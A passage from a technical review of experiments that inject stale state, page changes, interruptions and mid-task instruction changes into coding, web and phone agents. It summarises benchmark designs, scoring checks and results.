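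Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define such an observation formally. Let *o*ᵢ be what the agent got when it read a resource *R* at step *i*. The observation is *stale* at a later step *j* if it is still in the model's input and

*o*ᵢ ≠ readⱼ(*R*),

where readⱼ(*R*) is what a new read would return at step *j*. The old text looks the same whether or not it is stale, so the agent needs something newer to tell, such as another read, a failing test or a message.

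### A configuration file that changes back

In this invented example, a user asks a coding agent to stop a shop's checkout from timing out and then update the documentation. The agent raises the timeout in a configuration file from 5 seconds to 30, runs the tests, which pass, and writes in its notes that the timeout is fixed. While the agent works on the documentation, the experimenter restores the old value. The notes were correct when the agent wrote them, but the checkout will time out again.

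The evidence left in the version history depends on whether the agent had already committed its edit (saved it to the project's recorded history) and how the experimenter undid it.

| How the experimenter restores the old value | What the version history shows |
|---|---|
| Overwrites the file before the agent has committed its edit | No changes to the file since the last commit |
| Overwrites the file after the agent has committed its edit | An uncommitted change from 30 back to 5 |
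| Adds a commit that reverses the agent's commit | A new commit that the agent did not make |

The first case is the hardest to spot, because an unchanged file looks normal unless the agent remembers that it should have changed. In all three cases, the file's modification time is later than the agent's edit, unless the experimenter resets it. Rerunning the timeout test would also expose the problem, but the transcript already shows it passing, so the agent may see no reason to run it again.

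The experimenter also has to decide who supposedly restored the value. The agent should put the 30 back if an overnight script restored the value by accident, but it should ask first if a colleague did so on purpose. A scoring rule that checks only for the number 30 would reward the agent for overriding the colleague.

### Damage at the start, damage midway and concurrent edits

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested damage that was present from the start, giving two coding agents projects whose instruction file no longer matched the code. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the existing code in 4.2%. One of them, Claude Code, pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. Because the agents had no earlier belief to revise, the experiment doesn't show whether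 an agent would give up something it had already verified.

Damage introduced midway does test this if the agent has already read or changed the affected item. So do concurrent edits, where another user or process works on the same files. With concurrent edits, the agent can also damage the other party's work. If it rewrites a whole file from the copy it read earlier, it erases whatever the other party has added since. *CoAgent* (2026), which studies agents that share files and databases, describes an agent's view of the outside world as the sum of what it has perceived so far. Jarmak points out that two agents can start from the same commit and hold different uncommitted edits, so neither could detect that its view is out of date by comparing commits.

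### Ways to damage a working environment

| Technique | How the agent is likely to encounter it |
|---|---|
| Reverting a commit | Its earlier fix is gone, and a test that passed now fails |
| Editing a file | Usually silently, if the new content is valid |
| Deleting a file | A "file not found" error the next time something needs it |
| Breaking a dependency, by removing a library or changing its version | A failed import or build, or a silent change in behavior |
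| Filling the disk | Failed writes, sometimes with half-written files left behind |
| Killing a process, such as a local web server | A refused connection |
| Changing permissions | A "permission denied" error |

Some tools only imitate these faults. The documentation for Bernstein, a program that coordinates several coding agents, describes a "disk full" command that writes a marker file instead of filling the disk. Only components that check for the marker refuse to write, so an agent using ordinary shell commands might never be affected. Bernstein's command for removing a file deletes a real one, but it picks the file at random and leaves a backup copy beside the original. The file may be irrelevant to the task, and an agent that lists the folder will see the backup, which hints at the deletion and makes it easy to undo.

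*Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes a test container that can insert errors between programs and the operating system. Every program that makes the affected call receives the error, as it would after real damage, though the file on disk may be intact. This is closer to returning a false result from all tools at once than to corrupting the file.

Faults can also hit the agent itself. *MA-Mesh* (2026) ran each agent in its own container and used Chaos Mesh, a fault-injection platform, to disrupt file reads and writes, use up memory and processor time, and drop network packets. The dropped packets included some of the agents' requests to their language models, so a run could fail because the model's responses didn't arrive. Such a failure isn't evidence of how the model handles a damaged environment. A full disk can similarly interfere with the harness if it writes its log there, so the log should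 be stored elsewhere.

### Checking that the fault is fair

A state fault needs three checks: that the task can still be solved, that the fault matters to it, and that the tests detect the fault. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, write such checks as three equations. Their benchmark applies a user's mistaken code edit while an agent is repairing a bug. Let *V* be 1 if the tests for the repair pass and 0 if they fail. Let *R*⁻ be the repository with only the user's edit, *R*\* the repository with only the reference repair, and *R*⁻\* the repository with both. An edit qualifies if

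*V*(*R*⁻) = 0, *V*(*R*\*) = 1 and *V*(*R*⁻\*) = 0.

The first condition means that the edit doesn't solve the task by itself. The second shows that the agent can still reach a solution by removing the edit. The third shows that the edit spoils a correct repair and that the tests detect this. For 42 of the 192 edits, however, the reference repair could not be applied after the edit, so nobody could test the combination. These edits overlap with the repair, but the third condition doesn't show that they conflict with it. An agent that simply rewrote those lines would remove the fault without noticing it.

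*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds checks on the scoring. A scripted solution that ignores the change must fail, and one that adapts to it must pass using only the tools the agent will have. A second, different solution must also pass, so that scoring doesn't depend on following the author's approach. Several deliberately wrong repairs must fail.

Two benchmarks in which the fault is the task itself show how to specify faults in more detail. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WITNESSGYM*, inject bugs into Java projects and ask agents to write a program that exposes each one. To build a case, they:

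1. Add logging to every function and run the project's tests, to record which functions each test reaches.
2. Have a coding agent insert a bug of a chosen type into one of the functions that a given test reaches.
3. Rebuild the project and rerun that test.
4. If the test doesn't expose the bug, return the output to the coding agent and try again, up to a limit.
5. Restructure the surrounding code to make the bug less recognisable, undoing any change that stops the test from exposing it.

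The procedure produced 1,300 cases of ten bug types in six projects, and it ensures that each bug is reachable and detectable. An experimenter who injects a fault mid-run would still have to show that it affects the agent's task, since a bug in the invoice code is harmless to an agent fixing the login page.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults by layer. A *configuration* fault changes deployment settings, such as a timeout or the number of copies of a service. An *image* fault is a small change to the service's code or packaged software. A *runtime* fault emerges after the system has started, either before or during the agent's run. The layer determines what a repair requires, and an agent that can change only settings cannot rebuild faulty code. *Incident-Arena* therefore also specifies the agent's access, which ranges from a few diagnostic commands to the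 source files and the ability to rebuild.

Each of their 20 tasks must pass two trial runs, one in which a known solution succeeds and one in which doing nothing fails. The second run is especially important for killed processes, because many systems restart them automatically and the fault may disappear before the agent sees it. After the agent's repair, the scoring software checks the service under continuing traffic, and restarts it or triggers the fault again, to catch repairs that don't last. The best agent passed 64.3% of its trials. Tests need checking even in established benchmarks. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) removed 34 of 523 candidate tasks because the tests didn't fail and pass when they should.

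### What happens when the workspace changes midway

Few experiments change a coding agent's workspace during a run, and those that do are recent. Tan and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no existing coding benchmark let users change the code during a task, although they found such changes in 59.0% of the real coding sessions they analysed.

One study tested nine models on 200 bug-repair tasks, three times each, using a harness that edited the code while the agent worked. The edits changed seven lines on average and targeted code that other models had read or edited when attempting the same task. The harness applied an edit when the agent first reached that code, and tried to reapply it up to twice more. Each time, a simulated user sent a message defending the edit. The share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, with losses ranging from 1.3 to 16.5 points.

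The user's messages make the result harder to interpret, because by the third one the user insists that the agent stop rewriting the code. An agent that leaves the bad code in place may have missed the conflict, or it may be obeying the user. Tan and colleagues tested the silent edit and the message separately on four of the models. The edit alone lowered scores by 1.0, 2.5, 4.0 and 9.5 points, while the message alone changed them by between −2.0 and +3.0 points. Each figure comes from a single run of the tasks, so the smaller losses could be chance.

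Another control replaced the mistaken edit with a helpful one that completed part of the repair. This is a disturbance, since it breaks nothing. It lowered the average for seven models by only 0.1 points, whereas the mistaken edit lowered it by 7.2. The comparison isn't exact, because the helpful edit came only once and only after the agent had changed the code. But in the test with four models, a single mistaken edit with its message still lowered the average by 4.0 points. This supports the conclusion that the conflict causes most of the harm and the interruption very little.

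The number of edits an agent received also depended on its behavior. Claude Opus 4.8 typically undid the edit and rewrote the code, so the harness could no longer apply it. In 6.4% of all runs, the edit never changed the repository. Tan and colleagues kept these runs, so the average loss is probably an underestimate. The user's faulty code was still active in 63.3% of the 526 failures they examined on tasks that the model had solved without the edit.

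Huang and colleagues cover a wider range of changes. Their benchmark has 120 scenarios in 12 families, including edits by collaborators, changes to dependencies, and replaced processes, ports or locks. The agent works normally up to one of nine preset points. The harness then saves the state and continues from it twice, once with the change and once without. Both continuations share a history, so earlier differences between runs cannot explain the result. All 17 systems did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest success rate without the change, fell from 67.35% to 24.79%.

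Some of that drop may not reflect lost ability, because the continuation with the change has to pass extra checks, including one that the agent looked at the new state before its first edit. In a scikit-learn task, the agent's code passed the original tests, but the run failed partly because the agent had not queried the updated source again after editing. An ordinary user might accept that code. Scoring both continuations on the final code alone, as well as on the full set of checks, would show how much of the gap comes from the extra requirements.

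Other failures did real harm. In a Django task, a collaborator added a function that controls when database changes can cancel each other out. The agent first used the function, then deleted it while finishing its own repair. All 39 original tests passed because they predated the collaborator's work. In a task on Fluentd, a program that collects logs, a running worker process was replaced and code was added to tell the new worker's messages from the old one's. The agent fixed the original bug, but its version accepted a message from the old worker.

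Every system scored zero on two of the families: changes to tools or sessions, and evidence that had gone out of date. Sixteen of the 17 systems also scored zero on changes to processes and other running resources. An agent gets credit only if it succeeds in both continuations, with and without the change, or if it finished the task before the change. Huang and colleagues published four detailed cases from the two all-zero families, and in all four GPT-5.6 Sol also failed the continuation with no change, so the zeros in those cases don't measure how the agent responded to the change. The comparison also lacks a second unchanged continuation, which would show how often an agent succeeds again from the same state.

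In one of their controls, the researchers gave five systems a notice that something had changed, then added a view of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised scores by 6.0 to 8.7 points, and removing the old conversation gave the largest gain in four of the five systems. This suggests that outdated text misleads agents even when current information is available. But the old conversation was removed only after the other two steps, so this control doesn't show how much removing it alone would help.

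Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of a stale reading more narrowly. They put the documents for 40 factual questions into files and altered a key fact in each set. As soon as the agent had read the altered text, the harness restored the original, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the restored version. When the files stayed correct throughout, all three models answered every question correctly. When the files were altered and then restored, the models answered 15, 20 and 24 questions correctly. These counts may be too high, because the questions come from a public dataset and a model may already know the true answer.

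The scores may also be too harsh, because some answers marked wrong may have matched the files when the agent wrote them. In 28 of GLM 5.2's 40 runs, the agent tried to answer before the harness had restored every file, and the harness then restored the rest without telling the agent. In another condition, a notice named the modified file, and GLM 5.2's score rose from 15 to 23. It was right in 17 of the 18 runs in which it reread a file after the notice, but in only 6 of the 22 in which it didn't.

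### Where a run first diverges

A final score doesn't show when a fault began to affect a run. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured this by comparing each faulted run with a clean one. They used 32 tasks with attachments such as spreadsheets, documents and images, and corrupted the tables and text extracted from them, for example by swapping columns. The corruption was present from the start and left the original files intact, so the study did not test mid-run state corruption, but the same comparison would work for that too.

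Each run becomes a sequence of events, and each event is reduced to its type, such as which agent acted next or which tool it called and whether the call succeeded. The wording and the returned values are left out. If *S* and *S*′ are the sequences from the clean and the faulted run, their distance is

*d* = ED(*S*, *S*′) / max(|*S*|, |*S*′|),

where ED is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The *first divergence point* is the earliest event at which the aligned sequences differ. Repeated clean runs on 20 of the tasks had a median distance of 0 and a mean of 0.05, so ordinary variation was small.

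Across 614 pairs of clean and corrupted runs, 40.3% took a different path but reached the same outcome, 39.9% changed in both path and outcome, 15.3% kept nearly the same path but reached a different outcome, and 4.5% changed in neither. In one spreadsheet task, stray symbols in the number cells lengthened the run from three steps to nine without changing the answer. Mazhar and colleagues call this recovery, but they define it by comparing the outcome with the clean run's, so repeating a wrong answer would also count.

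The method misses the 15.3%. If an agent passes a wrong number through the same sequence of tools, the event types match and the first divergence point reveals little or nothing about where the error entered. Comparing the values passed to each tool would catch more of these cases, but would also flag harmless differences in wording. When a fault is injected midway into two continuations of the same saved state, the histories are identical up to the injection. The number of steps from there to the first divergence measures how long the agent carried on as if nothing had changed.

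## Changing web pages and interfaces during an episode

An agent that works through a website or an app sees stored records only as pages on a screen, whereas a coding agent can open a damaged file and read it. An experimenter can therefore change the records, the pages or the connection that delivers them. "Page mutation" can mean any of four changes, each of which needs a different response from the agent even though the user's request stays the same.

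| What changes | Example on the airline's website | What would get the agent past it |
|---|---|---|
| The page's appearance | The "Select" button is smaller, tilted or lower down | Finding the button |
| The meaning of an action | One click only highlights a flight, and choosing it takes a double click | Noticing that the click did too little, and trying another action |
| The delivery of the page | The search page comes back as a server error | Reloading the page |
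| The record behind the page | The airline moves the Sunday flight to a later time | Reading the page again before booking |

A page can be changed before the agent first opens it or after the agent has seen it. Either way, the agent has to deal with an unusual page, but a later change also makes the agent's earlier observation outdated. Most interface benchmarks change the page beforehand, so they provide little evidence about how agents handle outdated observations.

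### Pages that fail to arrive

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, tested failed delivery using a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the browser and the website. It works like this:

1. The browser requests a page, and its settings send the request to the proxy.
2. The proxy decrypts the request. It keeps one encrypted connection to the browser and another to the server, and the browser accepts this because the experimenter has told it to trust the proxy's certificate.
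3. The proxy checks the request against the experimenter's rules. A rule gives a web address or a pattern of addresses, and specifies which occurrences to affect: the *k*-th request, the first *k*, every *k*-th or a random selection.
4. If no rule matches, the proxy passes on the server's response unchanged. If one does, the proxy delays or rewrites the response.
5. The browser displays what it receives, and the agent chooses its next action from that.

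The site's own content never changes, so reloading after the rule has run out brings back the correct page. Because the proxy is outside both the agent and the site, it also works with sites whose code the experimenter can't edit.

Kara and colleagues injected three kinds of failure. For a network error, the proxy waited ten seconds and showed an error page. For a server error, it returned HTTP status code 500. For a script failure, it delayed the page's JavaScript by ten seconds, which left some buttons and images broken or missing. The agents, all based on GPT-4o, attempted 660 WebArena tasks and 112 REAL tasks on copies of websites, and 643 WebVoyager tasks on live websites. In some runs, the researchers instructed the agents to refresh the page after a temporary error.

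| Success rate (%) | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with no fault | 12.4 | 17.0 | 42.0 |
| Network error | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1 | 3.6 | 41.0 |
| Server error | 5.3 | 7.1 | 30.0 |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0 | 8.9 | 41.0 |

Compared with runs without the proxy, adding it made tasks about 10% slower but didn't reduce success, so the faults caused the losses. On WebArena, the average run fell from 12.6 steps to about three after either error, because agents gave up early. On WebVoyager, the instruction to refresh restored almost all of the lost success, which means the agent could recover but usually didn't try. (For server errors on WebVoyager, the paper's text gives a gain of only 0.25%, which doesn't match its results table.) The same instruction did little on REAL.

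The software around the model also affected the results. WebVoyager's agent is set up to go to Google when it meets an error, which probably explains why server errors reduced its performance relatively little. Script delays of more than five seconds hurt the agents that control the browser with Playwright, while the agent that uses Selenium, a similar program, got worse only when delays passed 30 seconds.

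### Odd-looking pages and clicks that work differently

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared changes in appearance with changes in what a click does. They built ten websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Eight models attempted every task on the normal site and under six perturbations, with up to 100 steps per run. Scripts checked whether each run reached a series of checkpoints.

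| Condition | What the agent faces | Checkpoints passed (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The normal site | 54 | 62 |
| Noise | Hidden, decoy and redundant elements in the page's code | 50 | 64 |
| Chaos | Text and elements resized, rotated or moved | 46 | 64 |
| Failure | Clicks and typing that fail at random, with probability 0.35 | 46 | 67 |
| Pop-up | Windows that interrupt the task | 43 | 73 |
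| Explained remap | Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31 | 87 |
| Silent remap | The same, with no explanation | 26 | 91 |

Silently remapping clicks reduced performance by 28 percentage points, compared with four for noise in the code and eight for visual distortion. Agents whose clicks were remapped often repeated the click that hadn't worked. In 96% of these runs, the agent took exactly the same action at least twice in a row, and one agent did so 92 times. On the clean sites, agents repeated an action in this way in 58% of runs.

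Repeating a click makes sense when clicks fail at random, since the next attempt has a 65% chance of working. It doesn't help when the button needs a double click, because an agent's separate clicks usually come seconds apart. The two faults look similar at first, and the agent can tell them apart only by noticing that the click selected the item without opening it.

Explaining the rule on the page raised the average only from 26% to 31%, so not knowing the rule accounts for a small part of the loss. Agents may have missed the notice, or read it and kept clicking as usual. The sites remained usable, at least for people, since human testers passed every checkpoint under all seven conditions. With remapped buttons, they needed about eight steps instead of seven.

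The ranking of the perturbations depends partly on their settings. Bai and colleagues tested one moderate level of distortion and one failure probability. An experimenter could raise or lower either, whereas a remapped button never responds to a single click. Stronger distortion might have reduced performance as much as the remapping did.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, also found that changes in appearance did the least harm. They added 42 types of noise to 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks by editing saved copies of websites and the source code of apps. Five agents attempted the web tasks and two others the phone tasks, trying each task three times with noise and three times without. The share of tasks that an agent completed at least once fell by 16.0% for visual noise, 23.1% for controls that behave unexpectedly, 26.7% for misleading or contradictory content, and 35.3%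 for delays and interruptions. These are relative drops, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as 20%.

Each type of noise has only about five tasks, and the four categories contain different tasks, so the order of the middle two could easily change. The largest drop for any agent was 78.6%, for a phone agent that went from completing 14 of 35 tasks to completing three.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much the noise changed the agents' actions. They used an edit distance similar to Mazhar and colleagues', but divided it by the length of the clean run. This distance averaged 0.81 even when both the clean and noisy runs succeeded. Comparing two clean runs in the same way would show how much of that difference is ordinary variation.

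### Interruptions that depend on the screen

An interruption such as a pop-up or crash may appear on an unsuitable screen if it is set for a fixed step, because agents take different routes. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by triggering interruptions based on the content of the screen. Before each action, the harness reads Android's structured description of the screen and looks for chosen keywords. In a navigation app, for example, if it finds at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine", it displays a dialog asking for permission to use the phone's location.

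The agent's answer to the pop-up determines what happens next. If it accepts, the harness opens the settings page, and the agent has to find its way back to the task. If it refuses, the app closes. A static test, which inserts a picture of a pop-up into a recorded run, can't respond to the agent's answer because the next screen is fixed in advance.

The benchmark has 152 tasks in eight widely used apps. Interruptions lowered the success rates of all five models tested, by 17.5 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 80.3% to 68.4%, and AgentCPM-GUI-8B, a small model trained to operate phones, fell from 59.9% to 27.0%.

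Chen and colleagues also report a *robust success rate*, which, like UndoBench's conditional recovery, counts only the tasks that the agent solved without an interruption. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 73.8% of these when it was interrupted. The percentages correspond to 122 tasks solved without interruptions, 104 with them and 90 in both conditions. So Gemini solved 14 tasks with an interruption that it had failed without one, probably because of ordinary variation between runs. The same variation must account for some of the 32 tasks that it solved only without an interruption.

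Interruptions are much harder for agents when they can't simply be dismissed. Many dialogs included a button that closed them, such as "Close" beside "Install now". With both buttons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a robust success rate of 96.2% and AgentCPM-GUI-8B had 82.4%. When the dialog offered only the longer route, such as "Install now", the rates fell to 41.3% and 9.3%. A benchmark made up mostly of dismissible pop-ups would therefore make agents look far more robust than one without them.

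One crash also left the agent acting on outdated information. GPT-4o had typed a search term before the app crashed, and its history still recorded that step, but the crash had erased the text. The agent reopened the app, returned to the search page and pressed the search button without retyping the term, although the box now contained a suggested term.

### A record that changes after the agent has read it

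Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, set out to create outdated beliefs of this kind deliberately, and to prove in each run that they had done so. They used two office tasks. In the first, the agent books a clinic appointment that fits the user's email and calendar, and the clinic changes the location of a session after the agent has seen it. In the second, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the insurer changes the policy's limit. The correct payment is

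approved amount = min(claimed amount − deductible, current limit).

Suppose a customer claims £900 with a deductible of £100. The agent reads that the limit is £1,000, and the insurer then lowers it to £600. The correct payment is £600, but an agent that relies on its earlier reading will approve £800.

Each run follows the same order:

1. **Serve the old value.** The agent opens the policy page, which shows the original limit. The harness records that the site served the page and, separately, that the observation reached the model. Serving the page arms the trigger.
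2. **Change the record once.** At the agent's next eligible request, such as opening the approval form, the harness updates the limit in the database. A guard prevents a second update.
3. **Show the assigned information.** Before the final decision, the site shows either nothing extra or a panel whose content depends on the experimental condition. The policy page stays open to the agent throughout and now shows the new limit.
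4. **Record the submission.** The harness saves what the agent actually committed to the database.
5. **Check the run, then score it.** The scorer first checks that the events happened in the right order and that the model received what it should have. Only then does it check the committed record.

The first two steps must happen in this order because if the limit changed before the agent opened the policy page, the agent would read the new value and nothing would be out of date. The agent's own requests trigger the change, so the order is right however long the model takes to respond. The logs can show that the model received the old value, but not that it understood or remembered it.

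A run passes if the record is correct, there is only one submission, no other records are damaged and the final report matches what was stored. In the clinic task, the agent must also complete a follow-up step. Rereading the source isn't required, because an agent that is shown the new value doesn't need to look it up.

| Successful runs | Nothing extra | Reminder and link to the source | Current value shown |
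|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

In the clinic task, showing the agent the new location helped far more than reminding it to check. The agent followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with the reminder and link but not the new location. Showing the location may have helped partly by saving actions, since each run was limited to 48 and following the link uses some of them. The difference between showing the location and giving the reminder remains significant after correction for all 12 of the paper's main tests. Sonnet's improvement in the insurance task was significant in the test Kadu and colleagues had planned for it, but not after this correction.

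Opus 5 failed every clinic run without extra information and passed every insurance run. It reopened the policy page after the change in all ten insurance runs, while Sonnet did so in one. The insurance instructions refer to the policy in force at the time of approval, and the clinic instructions contain no similar hint, which may explain why Opus checked one source and not the other. Giving both tasks the same hint, or neither, would test this.

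The record changed in every run in the table, so the comparison measures how much the displayed information helps, not how much harm the change did. Measuring the harm would require running the same tasks without that change. Kadu and colleagues ran only a few such controls. In the clinic task, for example, Opus passed all three runs in which an unrelated session moved instead.

If the change never took effect during a run, the clinic task's rules call for a replacement run, but the insurance task's rules count the run as a failure. An agent could therefore be recorded as mishandling a fault it never encountered.

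Kadu and colleagues also tested the scoring software on deliberately corrupted run records, such as ones where the change had been moved to before the agent saw the old value. In the hardest test, a separate AI agent designed the corruptions. The software accepted 12 of the 39 corrupted records as clean and rejected 3 of the 16 valid ones, though Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected verdicts. A simple check of the logs caught only 4 of the 39 corrupted records. During development, their checks uncovered 11 defects in the system, 7 of them in code that had already scored a model's run. Without such checks, an experimenter could easily mistake a fault in the harness for a failure of the agent.

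### Actions aimed at an earlier screen

In EnvOS, the agent's click lands on the intended button, and the value behind it is out of date. A page can also change in the few seconds between the screenshot and the click, as with the shifted button in the flight example. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, call the result a *stale action*. At step *k*, the agent sees the screen *o*ₖ and chooses the action *a*ₖ. By the time the harness carries it out, the screen has become *s*′ₖ. Let *v*(*a*, *s*) be 1 if action *a* is valid on screen *s*, and 0 if it isn't. The action is stale if

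*v*(*a*ₖ, *o*ₖ) = 1 and *v*(*a*ₖ, *s*′ₖ) = 0.

In one run, an agent playing a colour-matching game chose the cyan square but took 5.8 seconds to click. By then the squares had rotated, and an orange one was in its place.

A related problem is the *premature observation*, a screenshot taken before the page has finished responding to the last action. Most harnesses wait a fixed time after each action before taking the next screenshot. In the official scripts for OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, this wait ranges from 0 to 10 seconds. A longer wait makes premature observations less likely, but a brief message may disappear before the agent sees it.

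Runs on a live interface can contain timing faults even when the experimenter injects none. On 100 OSWorld tasks, Su and colleagues estimated from screen recordings that 17.4% of an ordinary agent's steps were stale actions and 9.6% followed a premature observation.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates mismatches between the page an agent saw and the page it acts on, using web pages that change on a fixed schedule while the agent is deciding. The paper focuses on hostile websites, but an advertisement that loads late has the same effect. Ten agent frameworks were tested on nine constructed pages and five real sites.

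Seven of the frameworks click at screen coordinates. When the layout changed, their clicks went to the wrong target in every case. The other three refer to a button by its identity in the page's code, and layout changes never misdirected them. However, identifying the button correctly doesn't help when the result of clicking it changes. In one case, the agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it. All ten frameworks failed the cases with changing data and those with codes that expired before the agent could submit them.

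### Whether the model or the harness is at fault

If the page moves after the model's latest screenshot, a click that was correct for that screenshot can land on the wrong button. Two experiments support treating this as a failure of the harness rather than the model.

Su and colleagues left the agent's model and instructions unchanged and added a small second model to monitor the screen. The harness used the second model's output to stop the agent's reasoning when a dialog appeared, cancel a click whose target had changed, and take the next screenshot as soon as the page had settled. Stale actions fell from 17.4% to 8.3% of steps, and premature observations from 9.6% to 2.6%. Task success rose from 66.3% to 68.0%, less than the variation between repeated runs. Most stale actions on OSWorld were probably harmless or easy to correct. On 49 web tasks with pages that change by themselves, success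 rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, which is close to the variation between runs.

Jiang and colleagues tested a prompt change and a harness change on one framework, using all 14 cases. When the prompt warned the agent to be careful about page updates, the framework still failed every case. When the harness checked for page changes just before each action, the framework failed none. The check adds less than 0.05 seconds per step and leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds in which the page can still change. When it detects a change, it cancels the action and alerts the user, so the agent may avoid the wrong click without finishing the task. On a site with constantly changing advertisements, the check could stop the agent repeatedly.

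The model still affects the outcome. A slower model leaves a longer gap between the screenshot and the click, so a page that changes after four seconds may disrupt one model's click but not another's. An experiment that changes the page on a timer therefore partly measures the model's speed. The model is also responsible for what it does after a wrong click, once a new screenshot shows an unfamiliar page.

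In EnvOS, the agent could have reopened the source before submitting, so its failures depend more on the model's choices and instructions, and on whether the interface displays the new value. The harness may also contribute, because it gives the model only a short memo and a list of recent actions instead of the full history.

An experimenter can separate many of these cases by recording three timestamps for each failure: when the harness captured the last observation the model received, when the page or record changed, and when the action took effect. If the change came after that observation, the model could not have seen it in time, and the experimenter should repeat the run with a check just before the action. If the change came earlier and the last observation showed the new value, but the agent still acted on the old one, the timing of the screenshot can't be the cause. If the change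 came earlier but was visible only on another page, as in EnvOS, the result depends on whether the agent had a reason to go back and look.

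## Changing the instruction or interrupting the agent mid-task

A user who changes the request during a run tells the agent in an explicit message. This is a disturbance rather than a fault because nothing is false or broken, but it may make previously correct work wrong.

Changing the instruction mid-task isolates the agent's ability to update its goal and to reconcile finished work with the new goal. The agent doesn't have to detect an error, so an experimenter who has confirmed that the message arrived can mostly rule out that the agent failed because it didn't know about the change. The agent can still fail by continuing with the old goal, adopting the new one but leaving work that no longer fits, or throwing away work that is still valid.

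### Four kinds of change

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, define three kinds. An *addition* supplies a detail or requirement that the first request lacked, a *revision* replaces one, and a *retraction* removes one. A fourth kind is an *inserted task followed by resumption*, in which the agent sets its work aside, does something else and comes back. In the flight example, they could look like this:

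| Change | What the passenger writes, and when | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | "I need to land before 6 pm", after the agent has found flight 418 | Check when flight 418 lands, and keep it if it fits |
| Revision | "Sorry, I meant Monday", after the agent has moved the booking to Sunday | Move the booking again, and correct any confirmation it has sent |
| Retraction | "The landing time doesn't matter after all", while the agent is comparing flights | Reconsider the flights it had ruled out |
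| Inserted task, then resumption | "First send me the receipt for my outbound flight", before the agent has changed the booking | Send the receipt, then go back to the change and check that flight 418 still has seats |

A retraction can also cover the whole request. Suppose the passenger writes, "Forget it, I'll keep Friday." If the agent has only searched for flights, it should stop. But if it has already moved the booking and the airline has resold the Friday seat, the agent can't restore the original booking. It should tell the passenger what has happened and what is still possible, such as another Friday flight, without buying anything the passenger hasn't asked for. In this situation, a scoring rule that requires the original Friday seat would fail every agent.

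Huang and colleagues include a similar case, in which a cancellation reached a coding agent after an external operation had taken effect. The agent offset the operation with a second one, and the tool's record confirmed that this had worked. The run still failed because a separate check on the state of the workspace did not pass. A single pass-or-fail result would not have shown that the agent handled the late cancellation correctly.

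### Interrupting a web task partway

Zou and colleagues built their benchmark, InterruptBench, from the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a human-checked selection of WebArena's tasks. For each task and each of the three kinds of change, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an initial request and a later message. Together the two had to mean the same as the original task, so its answer key still applied. To create a retraction, for example, the model added a condition to the request and wrote a message withdrawing it. Each message also had to change the correct answer. The researchers reviewed all the messages by hand.

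They set the moment of interruption in three steps:

1. The agent carries out the initial request without interruption, and the harness counts its actions.
2. The harness replays that run up to a chosen fraction of its length, normally 60%.
3. The harness adds the user's message, and the agent continues from there.

The harness therefore interrupts a ten-action run after six actions and a 20-action run after twelve. The uninterrupted run also serves as a comparison. The scorer checks it against the final request, although the agent never received the update. The published case counts give these success rates:

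| Tasks completed (%) | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models combined, without the update | 10.6 | 2.7 | 20.5 |
| Six models combined, with the update | 36.0 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with the update | 55.2 | 53.9 | 51.5 |
| Mistral Large 3, with the update | 21.8 | 17.6 | 19.4 |

The agents clearly used the messages. But the table doesn't show how much the interruption hurt their performance, because Zou and colleagues did not report runs in which the agent had the full request from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 45% of the tasks with an addition, and it might have failed many of those anyway.

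The first row also raises doubts about whether every message was essential, since a fifth of the retraction runs passed without the message. An agent that obeys a withdrawn condition can still reach an acceptable answer. For example, a flight that lands before 6 pm is still fine when the landing time no longer matters. A retraction is therefore a weak test of whether the agent took in the message, unless the old condition rules out the new correct answer.

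In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. The agent left the old starting point in the route form and reported times for the wrong journey.

In a separate test, the initial request was incomplete, and each update supplied a missing part. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no updates to 42% with three. Because the updates added missing information, this increase doesn't show that interruptions themselves help.

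Zou and colleagues also moved the interruption to 20%, 40% and 80% of the run. They conclude that large models do better with later interruptions and smaller models do worse. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 47% at the earliest point to 57% at the latest. However, the published figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on all five websites at three of the four points. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the conclusion about smaller models is unreliable.

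### Late information and changed information

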